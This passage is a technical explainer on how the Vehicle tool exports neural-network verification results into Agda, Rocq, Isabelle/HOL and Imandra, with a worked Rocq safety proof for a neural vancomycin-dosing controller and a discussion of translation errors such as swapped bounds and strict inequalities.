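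The macro does not run Marabou, because a long solver run would then hold up every recheck of the file. Daggitt and colleagues decided in 2022 that checking the safety proof should never trigger the verification of the network. Comparing hashes is fast, and it still catches a network that someone replaced after the solver had run. (Agda's own caching can delay this, because Agda may skip the macro if the generated file has not changed.)

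`safe` is written as a theorem but is in effect an axiom. Agda has only the type of `controller`, so a proof from the rules of logic alone would work for every function of that type, including one that always returns 100. For two readings of 0, that function gives δ = 100, which violates the property. The term from the macro must therefore rest on something that Agda accepts without proof. Daggitt and colleagues confirm that the core of the proof assistant does not check the imported properties. Unlike a bare postulate, the macro also tests that the files on disk are still the ones the solver worked on.

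Because the controller is a postulate, Agda cannot simulate the car with the real network. An illustration in the 2026 paper defines a network with `callNetwork` and the path of an ONNX file, as if Agda could run it, but the file generated for the car declares the controller as a postulate. According to the manual, a macro could pass the inputs to the network and return the outputs, but this would be a significant undertaking.

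Agda's standard library has no standard representation of the real numbers, so Vehicle translates `Real` as the rational numbers, ℚ. This does no harm for the car. The weights in an ONNX file are rational, and a network of relu units only adds, multiplies and takes maxima, so rational readings produce a rational output. But sigmoid and tanh units use the exponential, which turns every rational number except 0 into an irrational one, so a function into ℚ cannot represent a network that contains them. Daggitt and colleagues warn that the translation is sound only for networks without such operations.

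### Rocq

```
Parameter controller : Readings -> 'nT[R]_(1%N :: nil).

Axiom safe : forall r, inRange r -> - (5/4) < delta r /\ delta r < 5/4.
```

In Rocq, `Parameter` declares the opaque function and `Axiom` asserts the property. This is the most direct import, with no macro and no reference to a cache. It uses the real numbers from MathComp Analysis, a library of formal mathematics, so the restriction on sigmoid and tanh units does not apply.

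The 2026 paper's comparison of the four systems lists both Rocq and Agda as integrated with the verification cache, but the Rocq file in its appendix has the bare axiom shown above. The difference is due to the version of Vehicle that generated the file, 0.23.0. For that version, Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes network properties as axiomatic assumptions and leaves it to the user to keep the file up to date. A second Rocq file in the appendix, generated by a development version of 0.23.0, also has axioms, even though Daggitt and colleagues exported it from a cache.

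According to the manual for version 0.26.1, Vehicle still writes an `Axiom` by default, but it now writes a `Lemma` when given the `--cache` option. When Rocq checks the file, the tactic (proof-building command) `vehicle_validate` runs `vehicle validate` and closes the lemma if the hashes match.

The tactic provides less than the word "lemma" suggests. The controller is still a `Parameter` without a definition, so the argument about the function that always returns 100 applies here too. With either keyword, the safety theorem depends on the solver's verdict. The newer form is more practical because a change to the network now causes an error in Rocq, whereas with the old form the user had to remember to export again.

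MathComp had no tensors, so Vehicle at first built them from nested lists of fixed length. These lists did not connect to MathComp's algebraic structures, and the older manual advised users to state properties entry by entry where possible. Daggitt and colleagues have since written a tensor library that represents a tensor as a MathComp matrix with a translation of the indices. Most of the algebraic laws for tensors follow in one line from the corresponding matrix laws.

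### Isabelle/HOL

```
locale CarSpec =
  fixes controller :: "Readings ⇒ Output"
  assumes safe: "∀r. inRange controller r ⟶
    -5/4 < delta controller r ∧ delta controller r < 5/4"
```

A locale in Isabelle is a named context with its own fixed objects and assumptions. Proofs inside the locale `CarSpec` can use the controller and the assumption `safe`. Outside the locale, the assumption becomes a premise of the theorem, so the car stays on the road for every controller that satisfies `safe`. This is the implication ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))) from the division of the safety proof into two parts.

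Daggitt and colleagues chose a locale to avoid adding an axiom to the global context. An incorrect assumption then affects only the theorems inside the locale, while a false axiom is available to every proof that imports it. But the verdict does not enter the logic. Isabelle has proved the implication but has no statement that this particular network satisfies ψ, so the reader must infer the safety of the actual car informally. Someone who later obtains a checked proof about a concrete network can instantiate the locale with it and derive the missing conclusion in Isabelle. Agda's parameterised modules and Rocq's sections could express the same kind of conditional theorem, though Vehicle does not use them for this purpose.

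The extra argument in `inRange controller r` is a side effect of the locale. Vehicle puts the definitions outside the locale, where no controller exists, so it passes the controller to each one, even `inRange`, which does not use it.

Tensor sizes took more work. In Agda and Rocq, a type can contain a value, so "tensor with two entries" is a type and the system rejects a third entry. Isabelle's types cannot contain values. Its existing tensor library has one type for real tensors of every shape and checks shapes only when it evaluates an operation. If the shapes do not match, the result is `undefined`, a placeholder about which the user can prove almost nothing. Vehicle therefore generates a new type for each shape in the specification, defined as the set of all tensors with that shape. It also generates a proof that the set is not empty, which Isabelle requires for every new type.

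These new types have to work with the library's operations on general tensors. Isabelle can insert conversions automatically, but it forbids conversions that form a circle, such as from `Readings` to tensors and back. Vehicle's library therefore defines a second, equivalent type of tensor. The library's functions take the first type as input and return the second, so the automatic conversions never form a circle.

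The Isabelle translation has no connection to the verification cache. If the specification changes, the user has to remember to export it again.

### Imandra

```
let controller : readings -> output = () [@@opaque]

axiom safe r =
  in_range r ==> (-5/4 < delta r && delta r < 5/4)
```

Imandra is a commercial proof assistant whose language is based on OCaml. Definitions in Imandra are normally executable programs, but the `[@@opaque]` attribute exempts the controller, which has empty brackets in place of a body. The `axiom` line then asserts the property for every `r`. As with Isabelle, there is no link to the cache.

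Imandra also lacks types that contain values, and Vehicle's solution is simpler than the one for Isabelle. In the generated file, the readings and the controller's output have differently named types, but both names refer to the same record type, with a list of dimensions and a list of entries. Imandra would therefore accept an expression that passes three readings to the controller or passes the controller's output back in as a reading. Vehicle's type checker has already excluded such errors from the generated definitions, but it cannot check the model of the car that the user adds.

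Earlier projects instead wrote small networks as executable functions in Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues hope to combine the two methods, so that Imandra has both the network's definition and the imported property.

### Turning Booleans into propositions

Vehicle has a single type, `Bool`, for everything that is true or false. Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans, which are values a program can compute, from propositions, which are statements someone can prove but whose truth may not be computable. For example, Agda can compute whether a given rational number is at most 0, but it cannot check every possible input to see whether a network's output always stays below a bound, so that question goes to the solver.

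The compiler has to decide for each expression which of the two it should become. In the car specification, `inRange` returns a `Bool`, but `safe` uses it inside a statement about all readings, so in Agda it becomes a proposition. (The generated file then capitalises its name.) Some functions need both forms, as in this specification, which follows an example by Daggitt and colleagues with some names changed:

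```
neg : Bool -> Bool
neg b = not b

step : Real -> Real
step x = if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1

@property
dips : Bool
dips = neg (forall x . step x <= f x)
```

Here `f` is a network. The function `step` returns 1 for numbers up to 0 and 0 for positive numbers, and `dips` states that the network's output falls below `step` somewhere. Both definitions use `neg`, but no single Agda function can implement both uses. In `step`, the result of `neg` is the condition of an `if`, so it must be a Boolean that Agda can compute to choose a branch. In `dips`, `neg` applies to a statement about all real numbers, so it must be negation of propositions.

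Vehicle solves this with another pass of its type checker, as it does to locate non-linear terms. First it replaces `Bool`, `not`, `<=` and the other logical operations with overloaded versions, each of which can stand for the Boolean operation or for the operation on propositions. The type checker then works out which one each expression needs. An `if` requires a Boolean condition, which settles the use of `neg` in `step`. A `forall` produces a proposition, which settles the use in `dips`. The definition of `neg` itself contains no clue, so the checker leaves the choice open and makes it an extra argument of the function. A final pass looks at how the rest of the specification uses `neg` and writes one copy for each case:

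```
negBool : Bool → Bool
negBool b = not b

negProp : Set → Set
negProp P = ¬ P
```

Here, `Set` is Agda's type of propositions. Under the same rules, some specifications have no translation. For example, an `if` whose condition is a statement about all real numbers would need a Boolean, but `forall` can only produce a proposition, so the type checker would report an error.

Isabelle/HOL and Imandra use classical logic and treat propositions as Booleans, so distinguishing the two matters much less there. The compiler still uses the same intermediate language for all four systems.

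Daggitt and colleagues give a short pen-and-paper proof that this pass preserves meaning. If the pass succeeds, each Boolean expression in the specification corresponds to one or more equivalent expressions in the result. The proof assumes that the type checker, the constraint solver inside it and the final copying pass are correctly implemented. It also stops at the intermediate language, so it does not cover the last step, where the compiler writes text in the syntax of a particular proof assistant and can introduce errors. For example, the specification rescales a reading x to (x + 4) / 8, and the Agda and Imandra files in the paper do the same. The Rocq file omits the brackets and has x + 4 / 8, which Rocq parses as x + 0.5.

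### The cost of adding a proof assistant

Supporting a new proof assistant takes two pieces of code. One is a function in the Vehicle compiler, written in the programming language Haskell, that turns the intermediate language into text for the new system. The other is a companion library in the proof assistant itself, with whatever definitions it lacks, and optionally a macro that calls `vehicle validate`. Daggitt and colleagues counted the lines for each system:

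| Lines of code | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell in the compiler | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
| Rest of the companion library | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |

A tensor library for Isabelle already existed, so the integration needed only 178 new lines besides the compiler code. The four translations total 3,335 lines of Haskell. Vehicle's support for training and verifying networks has about 19 times as much code, with 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python.

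Line counts are a rough measure of effort. Agda's tensor library is short because it is very basic, while the one for Rocq is meant to be general enough for MathComp itself. The counts also leave out the safety proofs, which can be hard to write even in a proof assistant that took little code to connect to Vehicle. Daggitt and colleagues started with Agda because they knew it well, but they describe its libraries as severely lacking for this kind of work. Agda has no standard formalisation of tensors or of differential equations, which most models of physical systems need.

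The figures also help estimate how much code someone has to trust. A bug in the 720 lines that write Rocq code could change the axiom, and so could a wrong definition of tensor addition in the library. A bug in the training code is less dangerous, because if it produces a bad network, the solver finds a counterexample and there is nothing to import.

### Why Vehicle is a separate program

Usually, the user states a goal in the proof assistant, a tactic translates it into a query for an outside solver, and the solver's answer is returned to the proof assistant. Vehicle instead starts with a property written in a separate language and translates it for the proof assistant.

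The line counts are one argument for a separate compiler. If the compiler were built inside Agda, Isabelle users couldn't use it, and each community would have to rebuild most of those 64,000 lines. A separate compiler also lets users change proof assistants when they need a better library. Daggitt and colleagues did this when they moved on from the car to a system that changes continuously over time, writing the new proof in Rocq instead of filling the gaps in Agda's libraries.

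Engineers also need the specification to train the network and to search for counterexamples, and many of them will never use a proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues argued in 2022 that proof assistants are a poor environment for such heavy computation. Training, solving and proof also place different demands on the compiler. For training, it must determine which parts of the specification are differentiable, for example. Vehicle can meet all these demands with one type checker because its language is small. A specification written directly in Agda could use any Agda feature, and the compiler would have to handle or reject each one.

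One drawback of the design, which Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge, is a larger trusted computing base, because the proof assistant has to rely on Vehicle's translation as well as the solver. Moving the compiler into the proof assistant would make it easier to prove the translation correct, because the code and the statements it produces would be in the same formal language, but the solver would still have to be trusted.

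The other drawback is that nobody can reason about the network's internal structure. Daggitt and colleagues reply that they know of no practical safety proof that requires this. They also expect that a network with meaningful internal structure could be split into several smaller networks, each with its own specification. This is plausible for controllers like the car's, whose weights mean nothing to a person. But access to the structure would help with some networks. For example, if every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output. A person can prove this for all such networks in a few lines, using their structure. If the network is an opaque function, the engineer has to state the same fact as a property and have the solver establish it by comparing two copies of the network, then repeat the check after every round of training.

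## A worked case in Rocq: a drug-dosing device with a neural controller

Daggitt and colleagues (2026) used Rocq for their second example, a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The concentration of a drug in the blood changes continuously, so a proof about it needs real numbers, exponentials and derivatives. Rational arithmetic in Agda was enough for the car's safety proof because the car's position changes once per step. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same device in more detail.

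Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. A neural network calculates each dose from five inputs: the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and a single output. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated data from 50 patients, in which a rule-based program set the dose every 12 hours for 24 days. They did not evaluate how well the network treats infections, because they only needed one that satisfies the safety property.

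The theorem is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, no matter how many doses are given. Unlike the car's theorem, it also covers the time between the controller's decisions.

### The concentration after one dose and after many

The proof uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume. If a patient swallows a dose D, the concentration after time t is

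C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

Here kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. At t = 0 both exponentials are 1, so the concentration is 0. It rises while the drug enters the blood faster than it leaves, and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

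t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ)

The Rocq file that Vehicle generated has kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, C_safe = 30 and a dose every 2 units of time. With these constants the peak comes at about 0.25, and each unit of the dose adds 0.0415 to the concentration at that point. By the time of the next dose, less than 1% of the peak remains. (The constants are not clinical. Sirman and colleagues measure concentration in millimoles per litre, and 30 of those would be over 40 grams of vancomycin in every litre of blood.)

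For several doses, with T as the interval between them, the total is

C_Σ(t) = Σ max(0, C(Dᵢ, t − i·T))

The maximum prevents the formula from giving a negative concentration before dose i, when t − i·T is negative. Elimination in this model is proportional to concentration, so the effects of separate doses add up and the sum is exact. Sirman and colleagues instead call it an overestimate, reasoning that the body eliminates more drug when the concentration is higher.

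A real patient may not follow the model so closely. For example, the drug-modelling package nlmixr2 includes *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin*, a two-compartment model of vancomycin infused into a vein in 28 heart surgery patients.

### A linear property of the network

Suppose the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose. The drug already in the blood can only decrease from then on, so the new dose is safe if its peak fits into the remaining room. This gives the network property ψ:

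c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe whenever 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe

With the constants above, ψ is roughly c + 0.0415·f(c) ≤ 30. It allows doses up to about 720 when there is no drug in the blood, and up to about 430 when the concentration is 12. Time no longer appears and the exponentials have become constants, so ψ is a linear inequality of the kind Marabou can handle. ψ sets only an upper limit on the dose, so a network that always chose 0 would satisfy it without treating any patient.

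The function f takes one number and the network takes five, so f is the network with the other four inputs held fixed. Marabou checks the property for all temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. A patient's temperature and white cell count change during treatment, but Sirman and colleagues argue that this does not affect safety because ψ is only about concentration. They are right as long as both values stay within the verified ranges, since the proof applies ψ to each dose separately. If the patient's temperature reaches 41 °C, Marabou's result no longer covers the next dose.

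The exact value behind 0.0415 contains e^(−kₑt*) and e^(−kₐt*), which are generally irrational, so Vehicle cannot express them. The user instead supplies a lower and an upper bound for each:

0.4149 ≤ e^(−kₑt*) ≤ 0.4150

0.3227 ≤ e^(−kₐt*) ≤ 0.3228

The property must never underestimate the concentration, so it uses the upper bound for the first exponential and the lower bound for the one that it subtracts. If the body absorbed the drug more slowly than it eliminated it, kₐ − kₑ would be negative and the choice would be reversed. The specification contains an `if` for this purpose. (The explanation in *Vancomycert* has the two cases the wrong way round, but the specification has them right.)

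Vehicle does not check these bounds. If someone typed 0.405 instead of 0.415, Marabou could approve doses about 12% too large. The Rocq proof guards against this with CoqInterval, a library that proves numerical bounds on expressions containing functions such as the exponential.

### The induction on doses

Sirman and colleagues prove the theorem by induction on the number of doses. With a single dose f(c), the total is 0 until the patient takes the dose. After that, the total is at most the peak C(f(c), t*). By ψ, this peak is at most C_safe − c, and therefore at most C_safe.

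Suppose the theorem holds for the doses so far, and the network adds a dose d at time τ. There are two cases.

If t ≤ τ, the new dose contributes nothing yet, and the total is within the limit by the induction hypothesis. This case requires d ≥ 0, because for a negative dose the formula would give a positive concentration before the dose, and the maximum would not remove it. The specification therefore includes a second property, that the network never chooses a negative dose.

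If t > τ, all the older doses have passed their peaks, provided that the interval T is at least t*. Their combined concentration at t is then no higher than it was at τ. Call that earlier value c'. The network chose d = f(c'), and the induction hypothesis puts c' within the range where ψ applies. The total at time t is therefore at most

c' + C(d, t − τ) ≤ c' + C(f(c'), t*) ≤ C_safe

For example, a first dose of 720 produces a peak concentration of 29.9. Two units of time later, the concentration is about 0.26, and ψ permits a second dose of about 716. The same argument works for any later dose. Vehicle cannot check the condition T ≥ t*, because t* may be irrational, so Rocq must check this too.

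The formal theorem leaves out the drug already in the patient's blood at the start. The starting concentration c limits the first dose, but C_Σ sums only the doses the device has given, and the network receives that sum when it chooses later doses. Adding c·e^(−kₑt) to the total would correct this. The induction would still work, because this term also only decreases.

### What Marabou and Rocq each proved

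Marabou proved linear inequalities about the network. Rocq proved that the concentration peaks at t* and falls afterwards, that the bounds on the exponentials are correct, and that ψ is enough to keep the total within the limit. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. It calls CoqInterval ten times and uses about 45 lemmas from MathComp Analysis on derivatives, limits and related topics.

That library lacked a lemma about the derivative of the maximum of two functions. The maximum may have no derivative where the functions are equal, as they are here at the moment of each dose. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the derivative exists wherever the functions differ, if both are continuous and differentiable there. They offered the lemma to MathComp Analysis.

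The induction works for any suitable constants, so nobody has to repeat it for a patient who eliminates the drug more slowly. But the constants are fixed when Vehicle compiles the specification, so the proof for that patient requires new bounds on the exponentials and another run of Marabou.

Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuously changing system with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. The qualifications matter because others had combined proof assistants with network verifiers before. In a University of York thesis, Attala replaced a Segway robot's conventional controller with a network and described a strategy, based on Isabelle and Marabou, for proving that the robot's behaviour changes by no more than a fixed amount.

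### Why reachability tools stop after a fixed time

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four reachability tools, including CORA and JuliaReach, attempted 12 benchmarks. In one benchmark, a car with a neural cruise controller must keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car in front starts to brake. In another, a cart with a rotating weight must stay within bounds for 20 seconds.

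These tools start with a set of possible states. They enclose everything the network could output for that set, then every state the physical system could reach in response, and use the result as the starting set for the next period. Each enclosure is usually somewhat too large, so the errors build up. A tool could in principle establish safety for all time if a later set fitted inside an earlier one, because the sets already computed would then contain every future state. The accumulated error makes such a fit harder to find.

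The dosing proof shows that one dose preserves the limit, whatever the concentration was before, and extends this to any number of doses by induction, without computing successive sets. Finding ψ by hand was possible here because each dose produces a single peak in concentration, and the formula for the concentration gives its height.

### The comparison with KeYmaera X

The earlier project that joined KeYmaera X to a network verifier also gives guarantees for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via dL* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a control envelope, which describes every action a controller may take in each state. For the dosing device, the envelope would be all doses from 0 up to the amount whose peak just reaches C_safe. An engineer proves in KeYmaera X that any controller staying within the envelope is safe forever. The method then derives a property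 of the network from the envelope, and a solver checks it.

KeYmaera X has the advantage when the physical system's differential equations have no explicit solution. Its logic, differential dynamic logic (dL), can prove properties directly from the equations, whereas the Rocq proof depends on the formula for C(D, t). *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the tool to a larger problem, proving that a car with a neural controller never collides with neighbouring cars on a highway, however long the trip.

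The two methods also differ in how they connect the solver's result to the rest of the safety proof. Teuber and colleagues proved on paper that a network that satisfies the derived property inherits the safety of the envelope. That proof covers every use of their method, but the solver's result never becomes a statement in KeYmaera X. Vehicle does turn the result into a statement in Rocq, but the statement is useful only if it is strong enough for the safety theorem, and showing that it is takes some work in the dosing example.

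### The nine axioms

The Rocq file for the dosing device contains nine axioms. Six are about the constants: 4.5, 3.5, 10, 30 and 2 are greater than 0, and 4.5 is different from 3.5. Vehicle exports every `@property` in the specification as an axiom, even one that it can settle by simple arithmetic. Rocq could prove all six, because the same file defines the constants.

The other three are about the network. With the constants filled in, they are:

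| Axiom | Concentration c | Claim about the dose |
|---|---|---|
| `safeFar` | 0 to 29.7 | c + 0.04154 × dose < 30 |
| `safeNear` | 29.7 to 30 | dose < 0.001 |
| `nonNeg` | 0 to 30 | dose > 0 |

The safety theorem has two hypotheses about the function that chooses the doses. In simplified notation, with `peak` for the highest concentration that a dose causes, they are:

```
Hypothesis safe    : forall c, 0 <= c <= 30 -> c + peak (network c) <= 30.
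Hypothesis non_neg : forall c, 0 <= c <= 30 -> 0 <= network c.
```

The axioms use strict inequalities where the hypotheses do not, because Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities in a query and negating "at most 30" produces "greater than 30". Sirman and colleagues therefore wrote "less than 30" in the property. At a concentration of exactly 30, that would require a negative dose, so they split the range at 29.7 and above that required only that the dose be very small. The change also turned `nonNeg` into a claim that every dose is positive. The network's last layer can output exactly 0, so they add a small positive number to its output when they export it.

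The three axioms do not imply `safe`. At a concentration of 30, `safe` allows only a dose of 0, because any positive dose would raise the concentration above the limit, but `nonNeg` rules out a dose of 0. The hypothesis is therefore false for the exported network, and the theorem does not apply to it directly.

Sirman and colleagues close the gap by treating any dose below 0.001 as 0. Let g(c) be the network's dose after this cut-off. When c is 29.7 or more, `safeNear` ensures that g(c) is zero, so the concentration does not rise. When c is lower, g(c) is no larger than the original dose, which `safeFar` limits. Both hypotheses therefore hold for g. Sirman and colleagues say their Rocq files contain a proof that `safeFar` and `safeNear` are sufficient. Daggitt and colleagues mention the matter only in a footnote, where they attribute changes in the specification to Marabou's limitations with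 strict inequalities.

The theorem is about the network together with a cut-off, so the device's software must include the cut-off too. Leaving it out would do little harm in this example, since a dose of 0.001 raises the concentration by only about 0.00004. But the size of the error depends on the cut-off chosen, and someone who reads only the theorem would not know that there is one.

Rocq offers some protection here. Anyone who tried to apply the theorem to the exported network would have to prove `safe` from the axioms, and the proof would fail at a concentration of 30. In a pen-and-paper argument, someone would have to notice the difference between "less than" and "at most".

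## Checking that the imported statement is the one the solver verified

Vehicle generates the solver queries and the proof-assistant axiom from the same specification, but with different parts of its compiler. The kernel receives only the axiom, and the solver receives only the queries and the ONNX file. No step in the workflow compares the axiom with the queries, or either of them with the controller that runs in the car. An engineer who relies on the safety theorem has to make these comparisons separately.

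### Comparing the axiom with the queries

The missing brackets in the Rocq file that Daggitt and colleagues print for the car show what such a comparison can uncover. The file adds 0.5 to each reading x instead of computing (x + 4)/8:

| Reading | Network input in the specification and the Agda file | Network input in the printed Rocq file |
|---|---|---|
| −3.25 | 0.09375 | −2.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
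| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 3.25 | 0.90625 | 3.75 |

For each of the two readings, Marabou checked network inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625, but the Rocq axiom covers inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, a range eight times as wide. The axiom therefore covers a large region that Marabou never checked.

The axiom is also wrong inside the region that Marabou examined. In the specification, the network inputs 0.9 and 0.5 stand for readings of 3.2 and 0, so the output y must satisfy −1.25 < y + 6.4 < 1.25, which puts it between −7.65 and −5.15. In the Rocq file, the same inputs stand for readings of 0.4 and 0, so the condition becomes −1.25 < y + 0.8 < 1.25, which puts y between −2.05 and 0.45. These intervals don't overlap, so the Rocq axiom is false for every network that passes Marabou's check.

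Rocq would not report a problem. The controller is opaque, and some functions satisfy the axiom, such as y = 0.5 − 2x₀ + x₁. The safety proof would also succeed, because it needs only the bound on δ for each pair of readings. But the theorem would be about a car whose software adds 0.5 to each reading. If someone built that car with the verified network, it would steer about eight times too hard near the centre of the road.

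The compiler may have dropped the brackets, or they may be missing only from the printed paper. In either case, evaluating the exported rescaling function at both ends of the range and comparing the results with the bounds in the query files would reveal the error. A test at 0 would miss it because both formulas give 0.5 there.

A proof can cover all readings at once. For the car, the engineer can import what the two UNSAT verdicts establish in the network's own units:

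```
Axiom queries_unsat : forall x0 x1,
  3/32 <= x0 <= 29/32 -> 3/32 <= x1 <= 29/32 ->
  11/4 < 16 * x0 - 8 * x1 + net x0 x1 < 21/4.
```

Here `net` is the network as a function of two numbers, and the fractions equal the decimals in the queries (0.09375, 0.90625, 2.75 and 5.25). The engineer then proves the property `safe` as a theorem by substituting x₀ = (a + 4)/8 and x₁ = (b + 4)/8 for readings a and b. The middle expression becomes `net x0 x1` + 2a − b + 4, and subtracting 4 from all three parts gives the earlier bounds of −1.25 and 1.25.

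With the printed Rocq formula, this proof fails because a reading of 3.25 gives x₀ = 3.75, which is outside the axiom's range. An error in the exported definitions can then no longer produce a false theorem about `safe`. A person still has to compare the four fractions and the coefficients 16 and 8 with the query files.

Writing this extra proof by hand closes the embedding gap, and is easy for a controller with two inputs. For a network that takes images as input, the engineer may have to settle for evaluating the exported definitions on a few examples.

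Parameter values need the same comparison. The command that Daggitt and colleagues print for the dosing device sets the absorption rate kₐ to 3.5 and the elimination rate kₑ to 4.5, but the exported file has them swapped. This is probably an error in the printed command. If Marabou had used the command's values, with matching bounds on the exponentials, each unit of a dose would have added 0.0323 to the peak concentration instead of 0.0415. Marabou could then have accepted a first dose of about 930, while the exported axiom limits it to about 720. Vehicle takes the exported values from the verification cache, so a mismatch is most likely when someone keeps a cache for each patient and exports from the wrong one.

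### Evidence that the compiler is correct

Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle's translation could change the meaning of a specification. They consider the risk low in practice because the specification language is small and the compiler simplifies it further before exporting. This reduces the risk from complicated language features, but it does not protect against a missing pair of brackets in the output.

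The evidence is stronger for the path from the specification to the solver. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) defined a formal semantics for Vehicle's core language and the languages of the loss functions and solver queries. They proved in Agda that the translations from the core language to both are sound, and that the loss function and the queries express the same property "in some general sense". They did not formalise the translation to proof assistants.

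The public repository for this work, Vehicle's formalisation, covers a smaller language called "MiniVehicle", according to its README. MiniVehicle has functions, linear expressions, Boolean constraints and `if`, and interprets numbers as rationals. The main theorem is that the simplified constraints have the same meaning as the original expression. The README lists quantifiers and uninterpreted functions as missing, but the car's specification needs both, because it begins with `forall` and treats the controller as an unknown function. The README may be out of date, so anyone who wants to rely on the proof for a particular specification should check which features the Agda code covers.

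The newer algorithm, which writes queries in VNN-LIB, has only an informal soundness argument. Daggitt and colleagues observe that nearly every step rewrites one part of the specification in place, so a person can check each step separately. The exception is when the compiler replaces a network application with new variables and has to move an equation such as x₀ = (a + 4)/8 to another part of the formula. Moving it is harmless because the equation only restricts x₀, which the compiler has just introduced.

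Only the equation-solving component of this algorithm does arithmetic, so if that component is correct for a given type of number, the numerical results of the whole algorithm are too. Daggitt and colleagues leave a formal proof for future work. The proof would have to define what a specification and a VNN-LIB query mean, including the function that each ONNX file represents, and show that compilation preserves this meaning.

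The pen-and-paper theorem about Booleans and propositions supports the path to the proof assistant, but it assumes that the type checker and the later copying pass are correct. The path also depends on how the logical operations are defined. In the paper's listing, Daggitt and colleagues define Boolean implication as `Or`. The two operations give opposite answers whenever the conclusion is false. For example, when a reading is in range and the output is unsafe, "if the reading is in range, the output is safe" is false, but "the reading is in range or the output is safe" is true. This too may be a slip in the paper rather than in the compiler. The proof would not have exposed it, because the proof assumes that this step preserves meaning.

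### Queries that are UNSAT for every network

Daggitt and colleagues' 2022 paper gives the bounds as 3.25 ≤ p ≤ −3.25. The swap is probably a misprint, since the finished queries have the correct bounds. If the compiler had sent the swapped bounds to Marabou, both queries would have been UNSAT because no reading lies in that range, and even a controller that always returned 100 would have passed.

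If the signs are swapped in the specification, the exported axiom has the same empty range as the queries. The axiom is true but useless, and the safety proof fails because nobody can show that the car's readings fall within that range. If the compiler swaps the signs only in the queries, the axiom has the correct range and the safety proof succeeds, although the solver has established nothing about the network. A finished safety proof is therefore good evidence that the range in the specification is wide enough, but not that the queries are correct.

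An engineer can test for an empty range by copying a query file, deleting the constraint that mentions the output, and running the solver on the rest. Only the bounds on the readings remain, so the answer should be SAT. In each of the car's queries, the constraint to delete is the last one.

Running the full procedure on networks that should fail is another useful check. A controller that always returns 100 breaks the upper bound on δ, so the second query should be SAT. The first query should still be UNSAT, because it checks for values of δ that are too low. Testing the first query requires a different controller, such as one that always returns −100. In both cases Vehicle should report that `safe` is false and give a pair of readings as a counterexample. These runs would also reveal a query with the wrong polarity or an error in how Vehicle combines the two answers.

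A parameter can make a range empty as well. The properties of the dosing device apply to concentrations between 0 and C_safe. If someone set C_safe to −30, the range would be empty, and every network would satisfy the properties. To catch this, the specification includes a separate property, 0 < C_safe, which Vehicle would report as false. Someone who looked only at the verdicts for the network's properties would miss the warning.

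### Strict inequalities

Marabou does not accept strict inequalities in a query. It can therefore check δ < 1.25, whose negation is δ ≥ 1.25, but not δ ≤ 1.25, whose negation is δ > 1.25.

A compiler could replace the unsupported inequality with a similar one that the solver supports. Whether this is safe depends on the direction of the change:

| Property | Correct query | Query after the change | What an UNSAT verdict proves |
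|---|---|---|---|
| δ ≤ 1.25 | δ > 1.25 | δ ≥ 1.25 | δ < 1.25, which is more than enough |
| δ < 1.25 | δ ≥ 1.25 | δ > 1.25 | δ ≤ 1.25, which is not enough |

The changed query must allow every counterexample that the correct one allows, and it may allow more. In the first row, the solver might return an input with δ = 1.25, which does not violate the property. The engineer can recognise this false alarm by evaluating the network. In the second row, a network that reaches exactly 1.25 would pass although it violates the property.

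The intermediate formula in Daggitt and colleagues' 2022 paper has the error in the second row. After the negation, it contains < −1.25 and > 1.25 instead of ≤ −1.25 and ≥ 1.25. The finished queries have the right inequality signs here too.

The output of a relu network can easily equal the bound in a property. The network N(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1) from the first example returns exactly 1 for every x from 1 upwards. If the property were N(x) < 1 and the query were N(x) > 1, the solver would return UNSAT, although half of the inputs between 0 and 2 violate the property.

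Such an error would not by itself endanger the car. With δ equal to 1.25, the car can reach position 3 but not exceed it, and the theorem counts position 3 as on the road. The axiom would still be false, however, and a proof assistant accepts conclusions drawn from a false axiom, however small the error. Verifying a slightly tighter bound, such as 1.24, avoids the problem in both directions.

The original property of the dosing device falls under the first row. Vehicle could have changed the inequality in the query automatically without risking a false axiom. But at a concentration of exactly 30, Marabou would then have reported a false alarm for a dose of 0.

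### Rational, real and floating-point numbers

The exported axiom is about rational numbers in Agda and real numbers in Rocq, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers. The difference between Agda and Rocq is harmless for a ReLU network. If a property holds for all real inputs, it also holds for all rational ones, so the Agda axiom follows from the Rocq one.

Neither axiom describes the deployed network exactly. Daggitt and colleagues concede that Vehicle's semantics assumes real numbers, while networks in practice use floating-point formats with between 4 and 32 bits. They call the best way to deal with this during verification an open problem. (Rounding inside the solver is a separate source of error.)

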